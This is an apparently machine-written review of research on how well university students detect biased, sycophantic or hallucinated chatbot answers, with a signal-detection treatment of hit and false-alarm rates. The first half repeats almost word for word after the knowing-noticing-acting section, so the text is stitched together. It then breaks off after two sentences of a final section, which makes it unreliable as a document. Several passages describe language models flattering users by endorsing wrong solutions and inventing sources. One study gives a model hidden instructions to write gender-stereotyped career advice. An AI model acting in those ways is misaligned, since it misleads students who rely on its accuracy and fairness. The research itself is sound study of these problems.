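# How well students detect bias and error in the output of language models, and how well they think they do

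## Biased answers, wrong answers and what counts as detecting them

Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write answers to prompts. Most university students now use these models for coursework, and some of the answers they get are unfair to a group, favour one side of a dispute, or are false. Researchers in education, psychology and computer science have begun to measure how often students catch such answers and how good students think they are at catching them. A student may feel sure of spotting a bad answer and still miss most of them.

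### What students use language models for

The most detailed recent figures come from a British poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates, commissioned in December 2025 by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 95% used AI in at least one way. It also found that 94% had used it for assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that. When preparing assessed work, 61% had asked for an explanation of a concept, 49% for a summary of an article, 40% for research ideas and 39% for help structuring their thoughts. A quarter had used AI text after editing it. Only 12% had put AI text directly into their work, up from 3% in 2024.

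Students therefore typically use AI to explain things rather than to copy from it. They often do not yet understand the subject, which makes mistakes hard to spot. A student who asks for a summary can check it against the article, but many probably do not, since 37% of the British students relied more on AI than on textbooks, lecture notes, webpages and other traditional sources, and 8% rarely used traditional sources at all.

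American students seem to use AI in similar ways. Dartmouth's *AI Survey 2026* (2026) polled a weighted national sample of 1,003 students in September 2026. Again 61% used AI to explain difficult concepts, while 8% admitted to copying and pasting AI text with little editing. Half thought their peers did this, so either students are too suspicious of each other or the 8% is too low. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, cite surveys by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation in which 57% of US undergraduates used AI weekly.

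The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) is much larger, with answers from 27,284 students, 88% of whom use AI in their learning. The share is 92% in Latin America, 85% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 78% in Asia-Pacific and 65% in the US and Canada. If the 88% is a plain average over respondents, at least three in seven of them must be Latin American. The global figure therefore supports little more than the claim that most students use AI, with wide differences between regions.

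### How a fluent answer comes to be slanted or false

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step it computes how likely each possible next piece is, given the prompt and what it has written so far, then picks one and adds it. It learns to estimate these probabilities in training, by predicting the next piece across a huge body of human writing. Developers then adjust the model further, often using ratings from people who compare its answers. Many chatbots can also search the web, but they write up what they find in the same way.

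A language model can write good prose whether or not the content is right. The references it invents have an author, a year and a sensible title because real references do. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student in a hard exam. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues argue that false but plausible answers persist because developers train and grade models largely this way.

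Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so training on their ratings can reward answers for sounding knowledgeable rather than for being accurate. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of causes. The same review cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are correct. But when a model is uncertain, its wording may not show that to a student.

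Slant comes from the human writing a model learns from. The model learns who usually appears in which role and what people usually write about them. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language Models*. GPT-2, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, predicted a narrower and more stereotyped range of jobs for women than for men.

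### Four kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues list statistical bias (error from using too simple a model of a complicated problem), psychological bias (predictable departures from rational judgment) and sociological bias (unfair prejudice for or against a person or group). Their working definition, any deviation from expected performance, is broad enough to include a fake citation and would not distinguish a biased answer from a wrong one. From here on, "bias" means only a systematic lean in a model's output for or against a group, a view or a kind of example, measured against a stated standard.

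**Stereotyping** is bias in how an answer portrays social groups, or in whom it includes and leaves out. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 undergraduates wrote career plans for an imaginary graduate. Some had help from a model given hidden instructions to follow gender stereotypes. Given the same biography under a man's name or a woman's, the model wrote about the man's drive and achievements and the woman's warmth and cooperation, and tended to recommend jobs that fit those traits.

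**Political slant** is bias towards one side of a contested public question. A student preparing an essay on rent control might get four developed arguments for it and one weak sentence against. Wang and colleagues mention a cruder case from ChatGPT's first months, when it seemed to write flattering limericks about liberal politicians and unflattering ones about conservatives. That example is too old to tell us much about current models.

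**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. One of the computer engineering students whom Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, questioned had seen it in worked problems. The student would supply a solution, sometimes a wrong one, and the model would solve the problem again the student's way because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong". (The model need not want anything; raters' taste for agreement is enough to produce this.)

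**Hallucination** is fluent content that is false, invented or unsupported. Another student in the same group asked a model for its sources and received "fake ones that don't exist". A third asked for a summary of a scientific paper and found that the summary included statistics that were not in the paper.

The categories can overlap. When a model endorses a student's wrong solution, the answer is both sycophantic and false. Ordinary users also define the categories differently. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of how men, women and non-binary or transgender people see ChatGPT, most participants could tell hallucination from bias, but some of them also counted it as bias when ChatGPT corrected their slang or used formal logic they hadn't asked for.

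### Biased by what standard?

A reader can check whether a cited paper exists. Bias is harder to establish, because calling an answer biased means saying that it differs from a fair answer, and people disagree about what is fair. One participant in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* said, "Unfair to me may be fair to you." Three standards for judging bias are in common use.

One standard is equal treatment, under which an answer is biased if it changes when only the person's group changes, whether the change is favourable or unfavourable. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) applies this standard by comparing a model's ratings of pupils from various backgrounds with its ratings of someone described only as "a student". When the models had little other information, low-income students scored up to 0.59 below that control in graduation planning. Asian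 students scored 0.36 to 0.46 above it in college counselling, and African American girls and women scored 0.37 above.

Another standard is balance, meaning roughly even space for each group or side. The last is that the examples in an answer should match the proportions in the world. These two standards easily conflict. For example, a list of ten important nineteenth-century physicists with five men and five women is balanced, but it misrepresents who was able to work in physics at the time, because a list that matched the historical record would be nearly all men.

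The experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows that a model can be unbiased by one definition and biased by another. Besides the stereotyping model, they set up a neutral one with instructions to suggest careers based only on the person's experience and skills. They labelled a job male-typical if men hold more than 60% of such jobs in US labour statistics. The neutral model recommended male-typical jobs to 67.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women, so it treated the two groups equally. But its suggestions were not balanced between male-typical and female-typical jobs, since two thirds of them were male-typical and the overall figures imply that only about 3% of the women got a female-typical suggestion. A model that matched the actual labour market would not meet both definitions either, because it would treat women and men unequally by steering them towards different jobs.

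This seriously complicates scoring students on detection. If a student reads one of those neutral career plans and sees nothing wrong, whether she has missed a bias depends on which standard the researcher chose, and she may have had a different, defensible one in mind. An experiment on missed bias therefore has to state its standard before it can count anything as a miss. This problem hardly arises with invented citations.

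### Hits, misses and false alarms

Once there is a standard, any single judgment falls into one of four boxes.

| | Student flags the answer | Student lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is flawed** | Hit | Miss |
| **Answer is sound** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The bottom row is easy to forget. If Amira and Ben each review 20 answers, 10 of them flawed, Amira might flag 8 of the flawed answers and 7 of the sound ones, while Ben flags 6 of the flawed answers and 1 of the sound ones. Amira's hit rate is higher, 80% against 60%, but her false-alarm rate is 70% and Ben's is 10%. Ben is much better at telling good answers from bad, and Amira's higher hit rate comes mostly from her greater readiness to object. Psychologists measure this ability and this readiness separately, as sensitivity and criterion. Amira would still rank first in a study that showed people only flawed answers.

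Asking students about their past experience has a different defect, because it captures only the errors they noticed, or thought they noticed, and cannot show how many they missed. In Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey, 58 of the 63 students described hallucinations they had met. Some of these may not have been hallucinations, since 14% of the comments on hallucination problems were about answers that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant. An answer can have all these faults without containing anything false.

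### Knowing, noticing and acting

Discussions of student "awareness" often run together three things that need separate evidence.

Knowing, meaning the general belief that models can be biased or wrong, is common. The 100 university students surveyed for *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) saw AI bias as a real problem. Among Stephenson and Armstrong's British undergraduates, 35% gave false results as a reason to use AI less for their studies, down from 51% a year earlier, and 32% gave biased results, down from 37%. The fall is hard to interpret because the question was about what puts students off, and a student may know that models make things up and use them anyway. A few of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students thought that newer models hallucinate less, which might explain some of the fall.

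Noticing a flaw means picking it out in the answer on the screen. Students who know that language models can be biased or wrong may still miss the flaw, just as someone who knows a manuscript contains typos may still miss them.

The next step is acting, which means correcting the sentence, looking up the source, asking again, or dropping the answer. Students can notice a flaw and not act because the deadline is in an hour or the flaw seems minor. They can also act without having noticed anything. A student who habitually looks up every reference will catch an invented one without having suspected it. In the Digital Education Council's survey, half of the students chose a statement that they understand AI output may be wrong and that verifying it matters, and 30% chose one that they evaluate it systematically. Both statements are self-descriptions, so these figures measure neither noticing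 nor acting.

How researchers test for detection matters as much as what they measure. In prompted detection, the researcher shows students an answer and asks "was this biased?" or "is there a mistake here?". In unprompted detection, the researcher gives students an ordinary task and watches whether they point out or correct the problem on their own. Because the prompted question suggests that there may be something to find, I expect it to produce more hits than everyday use does, but also more false alarms.

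## Biased answers, wrong answers and what counts as detecting them

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write answers to prompts. Most university students now use these models for coursework, and some of the answers they get are unfair to a group, biased towards one side of a dispute, or false. Researchers in education, psychology and computer science have begun to measure how often students detect such answers and how well students think they detect them. A student may feel confident about spotting bad answers and still miss most of them.

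### What students use language models for

The most detailed recent British figures come from *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026). The Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025. Some 95% used AI, and 94% had used it for assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and from just over half the year before that. When preparing assessed work, 61% had asked for an explanation of a concept, 49% for a summary of an article, 40% for research ideas and 39% for help in structuring their thoughts. A quarter had used AI text after editing it, and 12% had put AI text directly into their work, up from 3% in 2024.

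Copying is still the exception. The typical user wants an explanation, often of something they do not yet understand, which makes mistakes hard to spot. A student who asks for a summary can at least check it against the article, but many probably do not. Of the British students, 37% relied more on AI than on textbooks, lecture notes, webpages and other traditional sources, and 8% rarely used traditional sources at all.

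American students do much the same things. Dartmouth researchers surveyed a weighted national sample of 1,003 students in September 2026 (*AI Survey 2026*, 2026). Again 61% used AI to explain difficult concepts, while 8% admitted to copying and pasting AI text with little editing. Half thought their peers did this, so students either overestimate their peers' copying or underreport their own. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) cites surveys by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation in which 57% of US undergraduates used AI weekly.

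The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) is much larger, with answers from 27,284 students, 88% of whom use AI in their learning. The regional figures are 92% in Latin America, 85% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 78% in Asia-Pacific and 65% in the US and Canada. If the 88% is a plain average over respondents, roughly three in seven of them or more must be Latin American. That fits with the 30,000-odd responses that the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education LATAM Survey 2026* (2026) collected from that region alone. The global figure is good evidence for little more than that most students use AI in their learning, with wide differences between regions.

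### How a fluent answer comes to be slanted or false

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step it uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute how likely each possible next piece is, then picks one and adds it. It learns to compute these probabilities in training, by predicting the next piece across a huge body of human writing. Developers then adjust the model, often using ratings from people who compare its answers. Many chatbots can also search the web, but they write up what they find in the same way.

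Language models can write good prose whether or not the content is right. An invented reference has an author, a year and a sensible title because real references do. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student in a hard exam. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers train and grade models largely this way, and that false but plausible answers persist as a result.

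Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so training on their ratings can reward sounding knowledgeable over being accurate. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, according to the review of causes in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). However, the same review cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are correct. But a student may not be able to tell from an answer's wording when the model's estimate is low.

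Slant comes from the human writing a model is trained on. From it, the model learns who usually appears in which role and what people usually write about them. *People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example in which GPT-2, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, predicted a narrower and more stereotyped range of jobs for women than for men.

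### Four kinds of flaw

The word "bias" has several meanings. Wang and colleagues list a statistical one (error from using too simple a model of a complicated problem), a psychological one (predictable departures from rational judgment) and a sociological one (unfair prejudice for or against a person or group). Their working definition is any deviation from expected performance. Under that definition, even a fake citation would count as bias, and there would be no difference between a biased answer and a wrong one. The two can be distinguished if bias is defined more narrowly as a systematic lean in a model's output for or against a group, a view or a kind of example, measured against a stated standard.

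Stereotyping is bias in how an answer portrays social groups, or in whom it includes and leaves out. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 undergraduates write career plans for an imaginary graduate, some using a model with hidden instructions to follow gender stereotypes. When the researchers gave that model the same biographies under men's and women's names, it wrote far less about achievement and independence for the women, and 93.5% of the time it steered them to a job held mostly by women.

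Political slant is bias towards one side of a contested public question. A student preparing an essay on rent control might get four developed arguments for it and one weak sentence against it. Wang and colleagues mention a cruder case from ChatGPT's early days, when it seemed to write flattering limericks about liberal politicians and unflattering ones about conservatives. That example is old and doesn't show how current models behave.

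Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. One of the 63 computer engineering students whom Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, questioned had seen it in worked problems. The student would supply a solution, sometimes a wrong one, and the model would solve the problem again the student's way because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong". (The model need not want anything; raters' taste for agreement is enough to produce this.)

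Hallucination is fluent content that is false, invented or unsupported. Another student in the same group asked a model for its sources and received "fake ones that don't exist". A third asked for a summary of a scientific paper and found statistics in the summary that were not in the paper.

The categories can overlap, as when a model endorses a student's wrong solution and the answer is both sycophantic and false. Users also classify answers differently. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of how men, women and non-binary or transgender people see ChatGPT, most participants could tell hallucination from bias, but some also counted it as bias when ChatGPT corrected their slang or used formal logic they hadn't asked for.

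### Biased by what standard?

Students can check whether a cited paper exists, but it is harder to establish that an answer is biased. Calling an answer biased means claiming that it differs from a fair one, and people disagree about what a fair answer would be. As one participant in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* put it, "Unfair to me may be fair to you."

One common standard is equal treatment, which counts an answer as biased if it changes when only the person's group changes, whether the change is favourable or unfavourable. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) applies this standard by comparing models' ratings of students from various backgrounds with their ratings of a control described only as "a student". When the models had little other information, low-income students scored up to 0.59 below the control in graduation planning. In college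 counselling, Asian students scored 0.36 to 0.46 above it, and African American female students up to 0.37 above.

Other people have in mind balance, meaning roughly equal space for each group or side, or accuracy, meaning examples that match the proportions in the world. These two standards easily conflict. If someone asks for ten important physicists of the nineteenth century, a list that matches the historical record will be nearly all men, while a list of five men and five women will be balanced but misrepresent who was able to work in physics at the time.

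In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, equal treatment conflicts with balance. Besides the stereotyping model, they set up a neutral one, with instructions to suggest careers only from the person's experience and skills. They labelled a job male-typical if men hold more than 60% of such jobs in US labour statistics. The neutral model recommended male-typical jobs to 67.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women, so it did about as well as possible on equal treatment. But its suggestions were not balanced, since two thirds of them were male-typical, and the overall figures imply that only about 3% of the women got a female-typical suggestion. Matching the actual labour market would not resolve the conflict, because a model that did so would steer women and men towards different jobs, which equal treatment forbids.

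This makes it hard to score students on detection. If a student reads one of those neutral career plans and sees nothing wrong, whether she has missed a bias depends on the standard the researcher chose, and she may have had a different but defensible one in mind. A researcher therefore has to state the standard before counting anything as a miss. The problem hardly arises with invented citations.

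### Hits, misses and false alarms

Once there is a standard, any single judgment falls into one of four boxes.

| | Student flags the answer | Student lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is flawed | Hit | Miss |
| Answer is sound | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The bottom row is easy to forget. Suppose two students, Amira and Ben, each check the same 20 answers, 10 of them flawed. Amira flags 8 of the flawed answers and 7 of the sound ones. Ben flags 6 of the flawed answers and 1 of the sound ones. Amira's hit rate is higher, 80% against 60%, but her false-alarm rate is 70% and Ben's is 10%. Ben is much better at telling good answers from bad, while Amira is mostly readier to object. Psychologists measure the first difference as sensitivity and the second as criterion. A researcher who showed them only flawed answers would rank Amira first.

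Asking students about their past experience has a different defect. It captures only the errors they noticed, or thought they noticed, and can't show how many they missed. Of Shoufan and Esmaeil's 63 students, 58 described hallucinations they had encountered, but some of these may not have been hallucinations. About 14% of the comments on hallucination problems concerned answers that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant, and an answer can have all of those faults without containing anything false.

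### Knowing, noticing and acting

Talk of student "awareness" often runs together three things that need separate evidence.

Knowing, the general belief that models can be biased or wrong, is common. The 100 university students who answered the survey in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) saw AI bias as a real problem. Among Stephenson and Armstrong's British undergraduates, 35% gave false results as a reason to use AI less for their studies, down from 51% a year earlier, and 32% gave biased results, down from 37%. The fall is hard to interpret because the question was about what puts students off, and a student may know that models make things up and use them anyway. A few of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students thought that newer models hallucinate less, which might explain some of the fall.

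Noticing means picking out the flaw in the answer on the screen. A student who knows that language models can be biased or wrong may still miss it, just as someone who knows that a manuscript has typos may still miss them.

Acting means correcting the sentence, looking up the source, asking again, or dropping the answer. Students can notice a flaw and not act because the deadline is in an hour or the flaw seems minor. They can also act without having noticed anything. A student who looks up every reference out of habit will catch an invented one without having suspected it. In the Digital Education Council's global survey, half of the students picked the statement that AI output may be wrong and that verifying it matters, 30% picked one about evaluating it systematically, and 15% claimed to go further. These answers are self-descriptions and don't measure whether students notice flaws or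 act on them.

The result also depends on whether the researcher asks students to look for problems. In prompted detection, the researcher shows an answer and asks "was this biased?" or "is there a mistake here?". In unprompted detection, students get an ordinary task, and the researcher watches whether they raise or repair the problem on their own. Prompted students know there may be something to find, so they probably produce more hits than they would in everyday use, and more false alarms. The unprompted figure matters more for coursework, because students doing coursework with a chatbot don't get that prompt.

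To hide their interest in gender bias, Hossain and colleagues told students that the study was about how people write career plans with and without AI. They left questions about the study's purpose until the very end and disclosed their interest in bias only after students had handed in their essays. Among students who worked with the stereotyping model, the share of sentences about achievement and independence was 24 percentage points higher in essays about men than in essays about women. Among students who wrote without AI, the gap was 12 points. Much of the model's slant therefore got into the essays, but the essays can't show whether students missed it or noticed it and didn't mind. Researchers have to ask students to find out, and they have to ask last because the question itself puts students on the alert.

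## How a gap between belief and performance is measured

In the example above, Amira caught more of the flawed answers than Ben, but she also objected to most of the sound ones. Researchers can measure that difference with signal detection theory. Psychologists and statisticians developed its modern form in the early 1950s, and researchers have since used it to study juries, medical tests and lie detection. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it for people who have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI systems. A student reading a chatbot's answer has much the same task.

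### Skill and readiness to object

Suppose every answer arouses some suspicion in the student. Flawed answers arouse more on average, but a sound answer that is badly written can arouse more than a biased one that reads smoothly, so the two ranges overlap. The student flags an answer when suspicion exceeds a chosen level, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the overlap shrinks, which here means that the student gets better at telling flawed answers from sound ones.

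The formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) use a function called z, which converts a proportion into standard units, meaning a position on the bell-shaped normal curve counted in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% gives a z of 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The formulas follow from the picture of overlapping ranges. Suspicion is measured in standard deviations, with the average sound answer at 0 and the average flawed answer at d′. If the student flags every answer above some level k, then F is the share of sound answers above k, so z(F) = −k, and H is the share of flawed answers above k, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels k and leaves d′, so d′ doesn't depend on how readily the student objects. The criterion c is the distance from k to the midpoint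 between the two averages, k − d′/2, and substituting for k and d′ gives the second formula.

A student with a d′ of 0 cannot tell flawed answers from sound ones. A student with a negative c is quick to flag answers as flawed, one with a positive c is reluctant to, and one with a c of 0 leans neither way. Amira has a d′ of 0.32 and a c of −0.68, while Ben has a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 0.51.

The sign of c is easy to misread because some authors leave out the minus sign. Its meaning also reverses if participants say "yes" to accept an answer rather than to flag it.

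### A warning that raises hits but not sensitivity

Suppose a university tests a warning message meant to help students notice biased answers. Students judge a mix of biased and sound answers before seeing the warning and a similar mix afterwards. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Biased answers flagged (H) | 60% | 80% |
| Sound answers flagged (F) | 40% | 64% |
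| z(H) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| z(F) | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Hits rise by 20 points, but the students are no better at telling biased answers from sound ones. A researcher who had used only biased answers would miss this and report a success. The students' d′ is about 0.5 both times, which is low. A student with that d′ who saw one biased and one sound answer side by side would pick out the biased one about 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports a similar d′ of 0.46 for people trying to tell the two kinds of image apart, and they got 58% right.

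The number of false alarms that come with each extra hit depends on how common biased answers are. If 10 of every 100 answers are biased, the warning leads students to catch 8 of them instead of 6, but also to object to about 58 of the 90 sound answers instead of 36. That may still be worthwhile if checking an answer again takes little effort. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists learned to go through all their X-rays with a loose criterion and then recheck the suspicious ones with a strict one. A warning that only loosens the criterion could work the same way for students who then check the answers they flagged, but it would do little good for students who simply stop trusting the chatbot.

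The percentage of correct judgments does not separate skill from criterion, even when the test includes sound answers. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people in a memory test. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old, so 84% of this person's judgments are right. The other says "old" much more freely, with rates of 98% and 50%, and gets 74% right. The lower percentage suggests a worse memory, but both people have a d′ of about 2 and differ only in their criterion, which is how readily they say "old". Percentages can also hide a difference in criterion. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* (2026) points out that a person who believes every statement and a person who disbelieves every statement can get the same score.

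Real training can do better than the invented warning. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation* (2026) covers 33 experiments, with 37,025 participants, on games and videos that teach people to recognise manipulative news. The training helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general. The experiments tested judgments of news, though, and a biased chatbot answer may use none of the tricks that the training teaches people to spot.

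### When the formulas mislead

The formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve for both kinds of answer, with the same spread. If the spreads differ, d′ changes when the criterion moves, even if the student's skill stays the same. Unequal spreads seem quite likely, since some biased answers are blatant and others barely visible. Researchers can't check the assumption from yes-or-no judgments, but they can from ratings, by treating each point on the scale as a separate criterion and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each one. The area under the resulting curve measures sensitivity without assuming equal spreads. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

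A single criterion may also be too simple to describe how students judge political slant. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, separate the general tendency to call information true from the tendency to accept what fits one's own views. A student might often flag slanted answers that favour the other side but rarely flag those that favour her own. Her criterion, c, could then be close to 0 when averaged over both kinds of answer.

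It also matters whether a set of answers includes both right and wrong ones. Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, asked 103 adults, about half of them university students, to judge 30 prepared answers to maths problems. Half of the answers were labelled "ChatGPT" and half "Computer". Twenty belonged to trick problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together and the bat costs €1.00 more than the ball, so the ball seems to cost 10 cents but actually costs 5. Participants accepted 68.0% of the answers labelled "ChatGPT" and 63.4% of those labelled "Computer". But for the trick problems, where half of the answers were right and half were wrong, the label made no significant difference to sensitivity or criterion.

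Acceptance clearly rose only for ten easy sums like 3 + 4, all shown with correct answers. Without some wrong answers, we can't tell whether the ChatGPT label made people better at recognising a correct sum or just more willing to say yes. A study of bias that uses only biased answers has the same problem, because it measures H but not F. A hit rate of 80% could come from excellent judgment, from Amira's habit of objecting, or from flagging answers at random four times out of five.

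### Overconfidence and its partner

To compare performance with belief, researchers usually ask how sure a person is after each judgment. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. Suppose a student judges whether each of 20 answers is correct, gets 12 right, and says she is 85% sure on average. Her accuracy is 60%, which is 10 percentage points better than guessing, and she is overconfident by 25 points.

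One student's figure is very rough. Someone whose long-run accuracy is 75% will get 12 or fewer out of 20 about one time in ten, so part of those 25 points could be bad luck. Averaging over many students reduces the effect of luck, but the result still depends on which answers the researcher chose. If the flaws in those answers are very subtle, accuracy falls, and overconfidence will grow unless students realise how hard the task is.

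People's confidence sometimes closely matches their accuracy. Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, put 60 general-knowledge questions about Japan to 87 adults with an average age of 46. On questions with two options, the adults got 73% right and were 72% confident. On open-ended questions, accuracy fell to 52% and confidence to 56%. However, these adults were judging their own knowledge, and they might not judge a chatbot's answers as realistically.

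Whether students are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong matters at least as much as overconfidence. Suppose the student who got 12 out of 20 right was 86% sure on average when she was right and 83.5% sure when she was wrong, for an overall average of 85%. Her confidence would then be almost useless for deciding which judgments to recheck. Taking 25 points off every rating would bring her overconfidence to zero, but the difference of 2.5 points would remain, so her confidence would be no better a guide.

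Yoshizawa and colleagues call this second quality metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it with an area like the one for d′, except that this one measures how well a person's confidence separates their own right judgments from their wrong ones. A value of 0.5 means that confidence gives no information about correctness, and a value of 1 means that the person was more confident in every right judgment than in any wrong one.

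The same distinction arises for language models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong, though its stated confidence is accurate on average. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of, the model would also have to withhold more than half of its correct answers. A student who rechecks only what feels doubtful faces a similar trade-off.

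"Confidence" can also refer to the chatbot's answer rather than to the student's judgment of it. A student who is 90% sure that an answer is wrong is confident in her judgment but not in the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measures people's confidence in the answer, using a score called expected calibration error. Researchers usually calculate it by grouping answers by stated confidence, comparing the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and averaging the differences while ignoring their sign. People's confidence matched the actual accuracy much less closely than the model's own confidence did. The score alone can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the underlying data for multiple-choice questions show that people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

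### What each design can show

Studies of students and AI mostly use one of four designs, and they differ greatly in which of these quantities they can deliver.

| Design | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ and c | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude survey | No | No | No | No |
| Ratings of one biased answer | Only with a cut-off for what counts as noticing | No | No | No |
| Planted errors with a report button | Yes, for reported errors | Only if researchers also count reports on sound replies | Only with both rates | Only if students also rate their confidence |
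| Mixed set with confidence ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the confidence scale is in percentages |

An attitude survey can measure how much students worry about bias or how good they think they are at spotting it, but not how well they spot it. Asking about specific outputs is better, but it still doesn't measure performance if the students also decide what was correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) had novice software engineering students rate 962 AI outputs. They called 82.2% of them perfect, 17.3% slightly flawed, and only five outputs seriously hallucinated. They were also about 0.43 points less confident, on a scale that went up to 5, when they thought an output had minor flaws. The ratings alone don't show whether the high share of "perfect" outputs reflects good outputs or missed flaws.

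In *Understanding and improving student recognition of AI bias in educational contexts* (Dao, 2025), all participants rated the same biased answer on seven-point scales, so differences in their ratings can't come from differences in the answer. But if a warning raises the ratings, students may have become better at detecting bias or just more inclined to agree that AI is biased. Only a comparison with ratings of an unbiased answer could distinguish between these explanations.

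Another method is to plant known errors in a chatbot's replies and see whether learners catch them while studying, as *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) does. This method is the closest to coursework, and it can also give a false-alarm rate if researchers count how often learners report correct replies. It is less suited to measuring confidence, because asking "how sure are you that this reply is correct?" after every reply would turn ordinary studying into a test.

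A mix of flawed and sound answers gives the cleanest measure of skill. *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) tested 38 engineering students on four physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong. The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time and the right ones 21% of the time. The pooled judgments give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.2 and a response bias (c) of about −0.30, so the students were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones but slightly too ready to reject. The paper concludes that students "do not reliably detect" hallucinated solutions, which seems too pessimistic for a miss rate of 8%.

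However, these results rest on only four solutions, and one of the two correct ones accounts for 12 of the 16 false alarms, so a different question could have changed the results a lot. Individual scores are even less reliable. With two wrong solutions, a student's hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 each to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 each to the number of wrong solutions and the number of correct ones, before calculating the rates. With that correction, a student who judged all four solutions correctly would have a d′ of only about 1.9, lower than the figure for the whole group.

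Deutsch and Oca also asked for confidence ratings on a three-point scale. A rating of "high" can't be subtracted from a percentage, so the study gives no figure for overconfidence. Its ratings can still be compared between right and wrong judgments, and most were high in both cases.

Mixed sets prompt students to look for flaws, so they measure how well students can find them when they try. Planted errors come closer to measuring what students do by default. A large difference between the two results would suggest that students lack the habit of checking rather than the ability.

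### Unreported does not mean unnoticed

Students who notice a flaw may not report it. They may think they have misunderstood, especially in a subject they are just learning, or they may just fix the mistake in their own work.

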